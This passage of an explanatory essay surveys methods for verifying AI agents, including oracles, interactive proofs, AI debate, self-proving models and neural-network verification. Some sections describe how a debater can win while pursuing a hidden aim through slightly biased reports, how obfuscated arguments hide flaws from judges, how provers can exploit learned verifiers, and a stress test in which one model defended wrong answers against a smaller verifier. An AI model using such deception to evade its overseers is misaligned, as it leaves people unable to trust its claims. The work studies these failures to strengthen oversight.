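- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer at random.

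The rules apply only to programs that halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle obeys them for every such program. In their example, a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time.

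The payments agent could likewise ask the oracle whether its own chance of making an unapproved payment is above 1%, then pay if the oracle returns 0 and refuse if it returns 1. If the chance were above 1%, the oracle would always return 1 and the agent would never pay. If it were below 1%, the oracle would always return 0 and the agent would always pay. The only consistent possibility is that the agent pays in exactly 1% of runs and the oracle returns 1 in the other 99%.

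If we read 1 as "at least 1%" and 0 as "at most 1%", the oracle never gives a false answer here, but it may answer the same question differently when asked twice. The problem is more serious for the universal claim, which requires a threshold of zero. An answer of 0 would then prove that the agent's chance of making an unapproved payment is zero, but an answer of 1 would mean only that the chance is at least zero, which is true of every agent.

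If the agent described above uses a threshold of zero, the oracle must always return 1, because any chance of returning 0 would give the agent a chance of paying. The agent is therefore perfectly safe, but the oracle never confirms it. A reflective oracle is a sound but incomplete verifier of the universal claim.

The restriction to programs that halt also excludes the search program S, which runs forever if the agent is safe. A verifier could replace S with a program that picks one history and a step limit at random, checks that case and stops. This program's chance of finding a violation is zero exactly when the agent is safe, but the verifier would again have to ask whether that chance is above a threshold of zero, and the oracle may return 1 for a safe agent.

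The proof that reflective oracles exist does not provide a usable one, but Fallenstein and colleagues show how to compute suitable answers in a special case. There must be finitely many queries, and their programs may consult the oracle only about one another and only a limited number of times. Computing the answers then means finding a Nash equilibrium of a game built from the queries, which is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

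### Verdicts that are right in the limit

Some verifiers can reach the right answer without an oracle if they are allowed to revise their answers. In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam independently described procedures that give a provisional answer and may revise it any finite number of times. Let V(x, t) be the verdict on agent x at time t. A claim is verifiable in the limit if a program can compute V and, for every agent x, the verdict eventually settles on the correct answer. The last revision may come after a minute for one agent and a century for another, and the verifier never indicates that its verdict is final.

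Ordinary testing is a simple case. The tester begins with the verdict "safe so far" and changes it to "unsafe" if the agent makes an unapproved payment. The verdict changes at most once, because later good behaviour cannot undo the violation. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) call this pattern convergence from below, with 0 as the starting verdict and 1 as the final one.

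Other claims need more revisions. To verify that exactly one invoice number triggers the fault, the tester starts with "no", changes to "yes" after finding one such number, and returns to "no" after finding another. For the claim that the lowest faulty number is even, the verdict may change each time the tester finds a lower one. If the first faulty number found is 5,000, the verdict can change thousands more times, but not infinitely many.

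The claims that are verifiable in the limit are exactly those that a program with the halting box can decide. Joseph Shoenfield published this result, the limit lemma, in 1959. To replace the box with a slow verifier, we run the program again and again with guessed answers, as the agent did with P, and report the latest result. The guesses that matter are eventually right. Conversely, someone with the box can ask whether the slow verifier's verdict will ever change after time 1, after time 2 and so on. The first "no" shows that the verdict at that time is final.

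A slow verifier therefore reaches the same answers as the box, but nobody can be certain that its current answer is final. If the verifier for the payments rule could always detect its last revision, it would be an ordinary algorithm for deciding that rule, and no such algorithm exists. For the Π<sub>2</sub> and Σ<sub>2</sub> examples, even a slow verifier is impossible. For instance, a tester might report "no more mistakes" after every week without one, but if the agent erred once a month, the verdict would keep changing for ever.

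*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct limit-computable strategies, which a computer can approach through successive revisions. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the players do not know which game they are playing.

In practice, a tester has to stop at some point. Bastounis and colleagues describe a system that accepts a time limit of M minutes and returns either a correct answer with an explanation or "I don't know". A larger M can turn "I don't know" into an answer. They prove that, for certain arithmetic problems, a system that is always right when it answers needs such a limit to solve every one that has a single solution. A tester who checked the payments agent this way would report either the unapproved payment or "I don't know", and never "safe"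 just because the time had run out.

### How to test an alleged oracle

Suppose a stranger offers a verifier a sealed box and claims that it can tell whether any given program halts. Svozil, in *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation*, considers such a device, which performs its first step in half a minute, its second in a quarter of a minute, its third in an eighth, and so on. After one minute it would have completed infinitely many steps, enough to settle the question for every program. Svozil argues that no commonly accepted physical principle rules this out in advance, though Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz report that most experts believe such machines cannot be built.

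The verifier can confirm a correct "halts" answer by running the program until it stops. A halting run leaves a finite record that anyone can check step by step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* uses this fact to show how a search through possible records recovers a program's output. But the wait may be extremely long, and the verifier cannot in general compute a deadline after which it could declare a "halts" answer wrong, because the longest running time among halting programs of a given length grows faster than any computable function.

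Running the program can refute a "never halts" answer but can't confirm it. A proof can sometimes confirm it, but no fixed set of true axioms proves every correct "never halts" answer. The payments rule depends on this kind of answer, because the box returns "never halts" for S when the agent is safe.

A fraudulent box might run each program for a billion steps and answer "never halts" if it has not stopped by then. It would pass every test that used programs that halt sooner. A longer test might expose this box, but for any finite list of questions, an ordinary computer could store the right answers in a table and give wrong answers to other questions. Svozil concludes that people can do very little to verify an oracle from its inputs and outputs, and reduces the difficulty to the problem of induction, the question of how finitely many observations can establish a general rule.

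Svozil also speculates that people can verify answers only up to about the level of NP-complete problems, the hardest of the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. For instance, if a box is said to solve a large timetabling problem, people can check the timetable it produces. This limit is probably too pessimistic, because computer scientists had already shown that a weak verifier can check answers to what are probably much harder problems by questioning a powerful prover.

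Checking can also be harder than solving. Bastounis and colleagues study the exit-flag problem, which is deciding whether an algorithm's answer is correct. In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments in the shortest time. The treatments deliver a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> per second, and the algorithm receives each rate as a program that calculates it to any desired accuracy. If a<sub>2</sub> is larger, the patient should receive only the second treatment. If both rates are exactly 1/2, any division of two seconds between the treatments is correct.

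Suppose an algorithm recommends two seconds of the first treatment, and a trusted oracle supplies a correct answer, two seconds of the second. The algorithm is also correct if the rates are equal, but it is wrong if a<sub>1</sub> is slightly smaller. If the rates are equal, a checker can calculate any number of digits without ruling out a difference in later digits. The oracle's answer doesn't help, since it is correct whether the rates are equal or a<sub>1</sub> is slightly smaller.

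For collections of problems like this one, Bastounis and colleagues prove that detecting the errors of an algorithm that always answers is strictly harder than solving the problems, even with access to true solutions. Randomisation doesn't help, because they could convert any randomised checker that is right with probability above 1/2 on every input into a deterministic checker that is always right. But the difficulty depends on how the numbers in the problem are written. If the two rates were written as ordinary fractions, a checker could compare them.

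### Cost, error and the exact question

An oracle answers every question in one step, however much computation the answer would otherwise take. Verifiers without one have to do that computation or find a shortcut. A company's own server has finite memory, so the halting problem is decidable for programs on it even without an oracle, and an oracle's advantage there would be speed.

An oracle also never makes mistakes, unlike the human judges whom some theories of AI oversight treat as noisy oracles. Suppose a box is wrong about one program in a million. Repeating a question doesn't help if the box always gives the same wrong answer. A developer who knows which programs the box misjudges could also write an agent for which S is one of those programs.

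Even a perfect box decides only whether an agent satisfies S. If S treats an approval for £900 as covering an invoice for £905, the box may certify an agent that overpays. If S omits a type of message that the bank can send, the certificate does not cover what the agent does when it receives one. Nobody knows how to write S for the claim that an agent never gives harmful advice.

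## How a weak verifier can check a stronger prover

A verifier may be able to use answers from a prover it cannot trust by requiring a proof of each one. An interactive proof is a conversation in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and researchers now use it to study how people could oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

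### Two balls and a colour-blind verifier

The prover in an interactive proof has unlimited computing power. The verifier can toss coins but must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The definition in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) also requires the verifier to be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability whatever strategy the prover uses, including one nobody has thought of yet.

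Suppose that a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. They repeat the following round 20 times:

1. The verifier shows the prover one ball in each hand.
2. The verifier puts both hands behind their back, tosses a coin, and swaps the balls if it lands heads.
3. The verifier shows the balls again and asks whether they have changed places.

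If the colours differ, the prover can see whether the red ball has moved and always answers correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the prover sees the same thing whether or not the verifier swapped them, so any answer is right with probability 1/2. The coin tosses are independent, so a cheating prover passes all 20 rounds with probability 2<sup>-20</sup>, about one in a million, whatever its strategy. After 20 correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the colours differ but hasn't learned which ball is red.

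The test works only if the coin toss is secret and the balls are otherwise identical. A cheat who spots a scratch on one ball will pass every round. The swaps must also be random, because a cheat could learn a fixed pattern. More generally, a prover can work out its whole conversation with a predictable verifier in advance and write it down as an ordinary proof. Interaction therefore adds power only when the verifier is probabilistic, as *iSMC* (2026), a paper on certifying the results of verification software, points out.

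### PSPACE and NEXP

Complexity classes group problems by the resources needed to solve them or to check their answers. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems, such as timetabling, whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a computer can work out whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length by exploring the lines of play one at a time and reusing its memory. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

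Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with one prover, as *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, recounts. No problem outside PSPACE has one. With two provers who cannot communicate, the range grows to exactly NEXP, a result that *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) lists alongside Shamir's. The verifier questions the provers separately, like a detective interviewing two suspects in different rooms. Neither prover knows what the other is asked, so the safest way for them to stay consistent is to answer from the same enormous proof, of which the verifier needs only a few fragments.

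The sum-check protocol, the main technique behind the one-prover result, could in principle settle the universal claim about the payments agent. Suppose an invoice has n bits and a polynomial f, derived from the agent's code, equals 1 for invoices that lead to an unapproved payment and 0 for all others. The agent is safe exactly when the sum of f over all 2<sup>n</sup> invoices is 0.

Take an invoice described by two bits, where x = 1 if its number is reused and y = 1 if last year's invoice had an approval. The agent fails when both are 1, so f = xy, and the true sum of f over the four possible inputs is 1. A dishonest prover claims it is 0. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, and the verifier rejects any polynomial of degree greater than 1.

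1. The prover sends a polynomial in x, supposedly the sum of f over both values of y. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 0. The true polynomial is x, whose values add up to 1, so the prover has to send a different line.
2. The verifier picks a random number r below p and finds the value of this line at r. Two different lines cross at most once, so the value is false except with probability at most 1/p.
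3. The prover sends a polynomial in y, supposedly f(r, y). Its values at 0 and 1 must add up to the false value from step 2, so this polynomial is false too.
4. The verifier picks a random number s, computes rs and compares it with the prover's polynomial at s. They agree with probability at most 1/p.

The cheat succeeds with probability at most 2/p. For n bits and a polynomial of degree d in each variable, the protocol takes n rounds and the probability of successful cheating is at most nd/p. Here p must exceed 2<sup>n</sup> so that a non-zero number of failures can't equal 0 modulo p. For invoices of 2,000 bits, the protocol takes 2,000 rounds, whereas testing every case would take 2<sup>2000</sup> tests.

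In general, the honest prover has to add up f over all those invoices, which no real computer could do. The verifier also has to evaluate f at numbers other than 0 and 1, which don't correspond to any invoice. Evaluating f there requires a formula for the agent's behaviour, so black-box access is not enough.

### Debate before a limited judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AI models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. Suppose one model defends a payment by citing an approval with the same invoice number, and the other replies that the approval is from last year. The judge can settle the matter by reading the date on the approval, without searching the company's records.

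Irving and his co-authors analysed an idealised version of debate in which the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm that makes no mistakes. A judge working alone can solve the problems in P. If one model supplies evidence for the judge to check, the judge can solve those in NP. With two models, the first chooses an argument x to make the judge say yes, and the second chooses a reply y to make the judge say no. The first can win if some x succeeds against every y. Each further turn adds another quantifier. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. For example, two models could settle whether a position in Go is winning by playing it out, while the judge checks that the moves are legal and counts the score.

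The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly when the judge makes O(log n) queries to the transcript. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length. If the input doubles in length, the judge needs only a constant number of extra queries.

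Debate and one-prover interactive proofs can both decide any problem in PSPACE, but debate gives a weaker guarantee. A judge in a debate may accept a false claim if the opponent fails to refute it, whereas the colour-blind verifier can catch a cheating prover without help.

### Oversight proposals by complexity class

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, used the same method to compare debate with other proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). Hubinger soon found stronger proofs for three of them and corrected the list. In the table, EXP contains the problems an algorithm can solve in exponential time, and R contains every problem an algorithm can decide.

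| Proposal | How it works | First list | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The model learns to copy a human's answers. | P | P |
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers. | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Imitative amplification (weak HCH) | The model learns to copy a human who can consult the model. | PSPACE | EXP |
| Approval-based amplification | A human who can consult the model rates its answers. | PSPACE | EXP |
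| Recursive reward modelling | A reward model learns the ratings of a human with AI help, and an agent learns to score well on it. | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | One model predicts the human's conclusion, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | Debaters can also question copies of their opponents. | NEXP | NEXP |
| Imitative amplification (strong HCH) | Messages can contain pointers to text too long for the human to read. | R | R |
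| Market making with pointers | Messages can contain the same kind of pointers. | R | R |

The proofs for EXP work by splitting a long computation into single steps. The human can ask the model for the state of the computation at step i, and i is short enough to write down even when it is very large. The human works out the right answer by asking the model about step i − 1 and applying one rule. If the model's answers always match the human's, they are right for step 0, therefore for step 1, and so on to the end.

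Hubinger makes three main assumptions. The human can solve any problem in P but nothing harder, and can consult the model while training it. The model can be arbitrarily powerful. Training succeeds perfectly, so the model is optimal for the human's strategy. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy under which any optimal model gives the right answers. The human may be unable to verify those answers, and to trust them would then have to know already that the model was optimal. The classes are only lower bounds on each proposal's power, so a proposal near the top of the table may be as powerful as one near the bottom.

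One commenter objected that people probably cannot build machines that solve problems outside P. If so, nobody can build the optimal models in the proofs, and arguments about what those models would do don't show that real ones are safe. The commenter also noticed that the proofs let the human consult the model in polynomial time, which is inconsistent with a model that solves such hard problems.

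Another commenter replied that the complexity classes make sense only as an analogy. If humans could solve every problem in P and machines could solve only those problems, machines could never outdo humans. People can solve a small instance of an NP-complete problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. This commenter still thought it useful to know what optimal training would produce, much as a proof that a learning algorithm would succeed with unlimited data gives some reason to trust the algorithm.

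I think the analogy is useful for ruling proposals out.

 Imitation learning, for instance, cannot take a model beyond its human teacher even if training works perfectly.

### Human judgement as a stochastic oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes the judge in debate more realistic by modelling human judgement as a stochastic oracle, which answers each question "yes" with a probability fixed for that question. For example, a manager asked whether an approval for £900 covers an invoice for £905 might say yes 70% of the time. The debate is about a computation M of T steps, some of which consult the oracle. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the verifier does much less work than running M would take.

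Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) restate the protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Debater A claims that M outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3, and debater B disputes this claim.

1. In each round, A reports the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1.
2. A and B jointly generate a random number, which neither can control, and use it with A's report to fix the bit.
3. If B believes that A's report is wrong, B can stop the debate. The verifier then samples the disputed step many times, asking the human if necessary, and rejects A's claim if the report is too far off.
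4. If B never objects, the verifier accepts A's claim exactly when the last bit is 1.

The number of samples depends on how sensitive M is to small changes in the human's answers. M is K-Lipschitz if changing each answer's probability by at most a small amount δ changes the probability of M's output by at most Kδ. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and the verifier takes 192d<sup>2</sup> log 100 samples. This number doesn't depend directly on T, but it is about 20 million even when K = 1. The constants are probably much larger than necessary.

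The theorem allows for random variation in the judge's answers but not for systematic error, because the oracle's probabilities define the right answer. If a forged approval fools managers 90% of the time, "approved" counts as correct. The model also assumes that repeated answers to the same question are independent, whereas a real manager would probably remember the earlier answer.

Holland and colleagues show that a debater can win honestly judged debates while pursuing another aim. In their example, a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe reaches the right verdict, but one debater picks evidence that suggests neglected maintenance. In the formal version, debater A shifts every reported probability up or down by Δ, depending on a hidden bit. If Δ is below 1/(16d) and both debaters take enough samples, A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that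 M outputs 1. If every step's probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99, the information the transcript reveals about the hidden bit grows at least in proportion to Δ<sup>2</sup>T, where T is the number of rounds, until it reaches a constant fraction of the initial uncertainty. For d = 150, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so Δ<sup>2</sup>T reaches 1 only after more than 5.7 million rounds.

To fix this, Holland and colleagues let B also challenge A's average deviation over the last W rounds. An unbiased A still wins a true claim with probability at least 3/5, while an A who shifts every report by 1/(d√W) or more wins with probability at most 1/150. A window of more than 256 rounds can catch shifts too small for the original check. But the proof covers only this way of shifting reports, and a debater might find another.

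### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a problem called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a debater divides all possible invoices into 1,000 groups and claims that the payments agent handles each group correctly. One group contains the reused-number fault, but neither debater knows which. The opponent may have good reason to doubt the overall claim, but can only guess which group to challenge, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The judge therefore usually sees a detailed argument in which nobody has found a mistake.

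In doubly-efficient debate, the opponent, B, can check each step by sampling it. Obfuscated arguments are a problem when the steps are too hard for B to check. Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) replaces the opponent with an estimator. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, the estimator gives each one a probability, and the prover chooses where to continue the argument. The estimator could give each group of invoices a 99.9% chance of being safe without finding the faulty one. If the prover doesn't know where the fault is either, it cannot tell which of these estimates to attack.

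An honest prover with a true claim could face the same difficulty, since a 0.1% doubt about each of 1,000 groups adds up to serious doubt about the whole. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable, roughly meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts do not change the conclusion much. Several independent pieces of evidence for one conclusion can provide this stability, but a claim that fails if any one of 1,000 parts fails is not stable.

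Under the guarantee described in *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the prover's claims are correct most of the time in equilibrium. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. The theorems also assume that any unstable parts of the computation are known to everyone, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Systematic human error remains an open problem because biases are similar across judges and over time. Evidence that appears independent may also come from a single source.

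### Checking human judgement without an honest opponent

The sum-check protocol needs a formula, and human judgement doesn't come with one. The one-prover and two-prover results extend to computations with an oracle if the verifier can also query a low-degree extension, a polynomial that agrees with the oracle on real questions and also gives values for inputs that aren't real questions. But a manager can't judge an invoice whose bits have values such as 7 or 12. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites a proof that, for oracles in general, one prover cannot always convince a verifier who does much less work than the computation takes.

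Chen, Kalai and Xi avoid this limit in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) by considering robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A dishonest prover has to falsify more than this fraction to change the result, so the verifier can catch it by putting a random sample of the questions to the human. If ε is 1%, a sample of 300 has less than a 5% chance of missing every false answer. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) reports that the number of queries needed in one version of the protocol is proportional to 1/ε. That version is an interactive argument, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* makes the protocols more efficient.

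Robustness suits the rate claim about the payments agent better than the universal claim, which a single missing approval makes false.

Chiesa and colleagues asked whether a prover could also keep its evidence secret. An interactive proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Suppose a company claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test, and the verifier must know the molecule to order a test on it. If no such molecule exists, a cheat can pick a molecule at random, invent results in which it passes every test, and run the honest prover's program on those results. The verifier sees the same messages as in a genuine case, and can detect the fraud only by testing that molecule. A verifier that reliably catches the cheat must therefore also test the molecule in a genuine case, and so learns the secret.

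They prove that some computation with access to a random oracle has no witness-hiding argument, even if the verifier may run for as long as the computation itself. Witness hiding is weaker than zero knowledge because it lets the verifier learn something about the secret, but not enough to recover it or find another that would pass. The result also covers debates in which only the honest prover knows the secret. If both debaters know it, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge.

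Digital signatures remove the obstacle. If the oracle signs each answer, the prover can show that it holds validly signed answers without revealing them. Chiesa and colleagues prove that every computation with such an oracle has a zero-knowledge argument that is quick to check, assuming that collision-resistant hash functions exist (functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output). This could work for the payments agent if managers signed their approvals. The verifier would have to trust the managers to sign only genuine approvals and keep their keys secret, but would not need an honest opponent or a robust computation.

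### Human verifiers who make mistakes

In these protocols, an algorithm is the verifier and consults a human. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes the human the verifier and allows for mistakes in carrying out the checks. Its main example is a conference schedule that a language model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap, then repeatedly picks one at random and checks the model's answer against the records. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing it, whatever the model says.

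Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim can pass a correctly executed check, and c the lowest probability that the human executes it correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q). The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The human rejects the claim after any failed check and accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems:

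- For every strategy the model might use, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ.
- If the model is honest and enough evidence can accumulate within K rounds, the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over those rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the human checks correctly.

The bound on human error must hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the model words its answers to cause mistakes, so an average success rate is not enough. Adding checks also strengthens the first theorem's guarantee against false claims but weakens the second's guarantee that a true claim will survive. With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. The second theorem then guarantees a true claim only a 0.9<sup>332</sup> chance of surviving, which is less than one in a trillion. The real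 chance may be higher, since some mistakes are harmless.

Smaller checks can sometimes help a weak verifier. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a proposed product of two matrices, multiplying the matrices by hand and running five quick randomised tests. Under their assumptions about human effort, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2% with the full multiplication and at most 3.3% with the five tests. These assumptions are illustrative, and no human took part.

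The same paper includes two stress tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions but had instructions to defend wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the verifier and could challenge Sonnet for up to 12 rounds. In the first test, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs (6.1%). In the second, Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model and had instructions to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs (9.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Haiku did not use the prescribed checks or the evidence threshold, so these results don't test the theorems. They also cover only two strategies, and another might succeed far more often.

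### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced self-proving models in 2024. Such a model learns to give an answer and then prove to a fixed, manually specified verifier that the answer is correct. For example, a model might answer that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and add that 53 = 212 − 159. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

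Zhang and colleagues explain that when a model proves its answers to a verifier, soundness has to hold against every prover, while the model's success at convincing the verifier is averaged over a distribution of inputs. A badly trained model will often fail to prove its answers, but the verifier won't accept its false answers more often than the soundness bound allows. The user can therefore rely on an accepted answer without knowing how the model works or how well it did on other questions. However, the method only works for problems that already have an interactive proof, and nobody has one for whether a piece of advice is harmful.

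*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) replaces the hand-written verifier with a learned one, which could extend the method to problems where nobody can write the checks by hand. The hand-written verifier's soundness does not automatically carry over to the learned one. Suppose a learned verifier accepts 1% of the false answers in a test set. If those answers share some feature, training a prover to get its answers accepted will reward it for producing that feature. The share of false answers accepted could then rise from 1% towards 100% without any change to the verifier. Ruling this out requires a bound on that share that holds for every prover strategy.

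## Formal verification of networks and of their outputs

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations, so people can prove things about it as they can about an ordinary program. Such a proof usually shows that for every input in one stated set, the output lies in another. Suppose the payments agent uses a small network to score invoices for fraud. A proof could establish that every invoice above £10,000 from a new supplier gets a score high enough to send it to a manager.

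*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form. For a network Φ, a set of inputs X and a set of unacceptable outputs S, the tool has to prove that

∀x ∈ X: Φ(x) ∉ S.

The input set X is usually far too large to test one input at a time. It might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one brightness step in each pixel. The tool therefore has to analyse the whole set at once.

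### Bounding the output of a small network

Many networks are built from the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, which both lie between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) − ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>).

We want to prove that y is never negative. The simplest method computes a range for each operation in turn. The sum x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> lies in [0, 2], so the first ReLU does too. The difference x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> lies in [−1, 1], so the second ReLU lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting gives y in [−1, 2], which does not prove the claim. The value −1 is impossible, because the first ReLU is 0 only if both inputs are 0, and the second is 1 only if x<sub>1</sub> is 1. The computed range still includes −1 because the method bounds the two terms separately,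 even though they depend on the same inputs.

Splitting on the sign of x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> solves the problem:

- If x<sub>1</sub> ≥ x<sub>2</sub>, the second ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so y = (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) − (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) = 2x<sub>2</sub>, which is at least 0.
- If x<sub>1</sub> < x<sub>2</sub>, the second ReLU is 0, so y = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>, which is at least 0.

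The split helps because the network is linear within each case, so we can simplify the formula before computing its range. Without that simplification, the first case would still give [−1, 2].

Practical tools track linear formulas for this reason. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Replacing the second ReLU with this line gives y ≥ (x<sub>1</sub> + 3x<sub>2</sub> − 1)/2, which is at least −1/2. This bound is better than −1 but still not enough. CORA, used in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, represents sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is a central point plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. Linear layers map one zonotope exactly onto another. For other layers, CORA uses a linear approximation and adds an interval large enough to cover the error. In the example, this gives [−1/2, 2].

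Branch and bound combines these bounds with splitting. The tool first computes bounds for the whole input set. If they don't settle the claim, it splits the set, either by the sign of the value going into one ReLU or by halving the range of one input, and computes bounds again for each part. It also searches for an input that violates the claim. For a ReLU network, this process can always reach an answer in exact arithmetic, because the network is linear once the tool has fixed every sign. But it may have to consider an enormous number of cases, since 300 ReLUs have 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of signs.

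Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every network.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose the puzzle is to find true-or-false values for several variables that satisfy a list of clauses, one of which is "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). ReLU(c − a − b) is positive when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. For each variable x, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only when x is 0 or 1, which excludes fractional answers. The network computes all these expressions, and its output counts as unacceptable when they are all 0. Some input then produces an unacceptable output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that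 was fast on every network could solve every such puzzle quickly, and so every other problem in NP.

### What the tools can prove in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared tools every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 specifications and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

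| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification for chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
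| Traffic signs, with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The ACAS Xu networks advise pilots on which way to turn. Under one specification, a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. When researchers first verified these networks, a single problem could take days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each.

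Most of the image problems concern local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for every image close to a given one. The difficulty depends on more than network size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its specifications allow only a few pixels to change. Transformers also multiply varying quantities together, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. To make verification easier, the benchmark uses transformers with only two or three layers and with one standard component replaced. These transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

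These success rates do not estimate the share of all networks that can be verified. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude problems that a basic method could already solve, which lowers the rates. Some developers train networks to be easy to verify, which raises the rates but often reduces accuracy. One such network classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and robust for only 66.0%. For a network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

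### Language models

Proofs about language models cover much narrower claims. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They try to prove that certain properties of the model hold under every small change to the numbers that represent each word. At the first layer, they analytically bound the model's attention (how much weight it gives to each earlier word). Earlier researchers had identified two parts of that layer, called attention heads, that both seemed to detect repeated names. For the smallest changes tested, Zhang, Huang and colleagues could certify one head's behaviour on all 60 test sentences, but the other's on only one.

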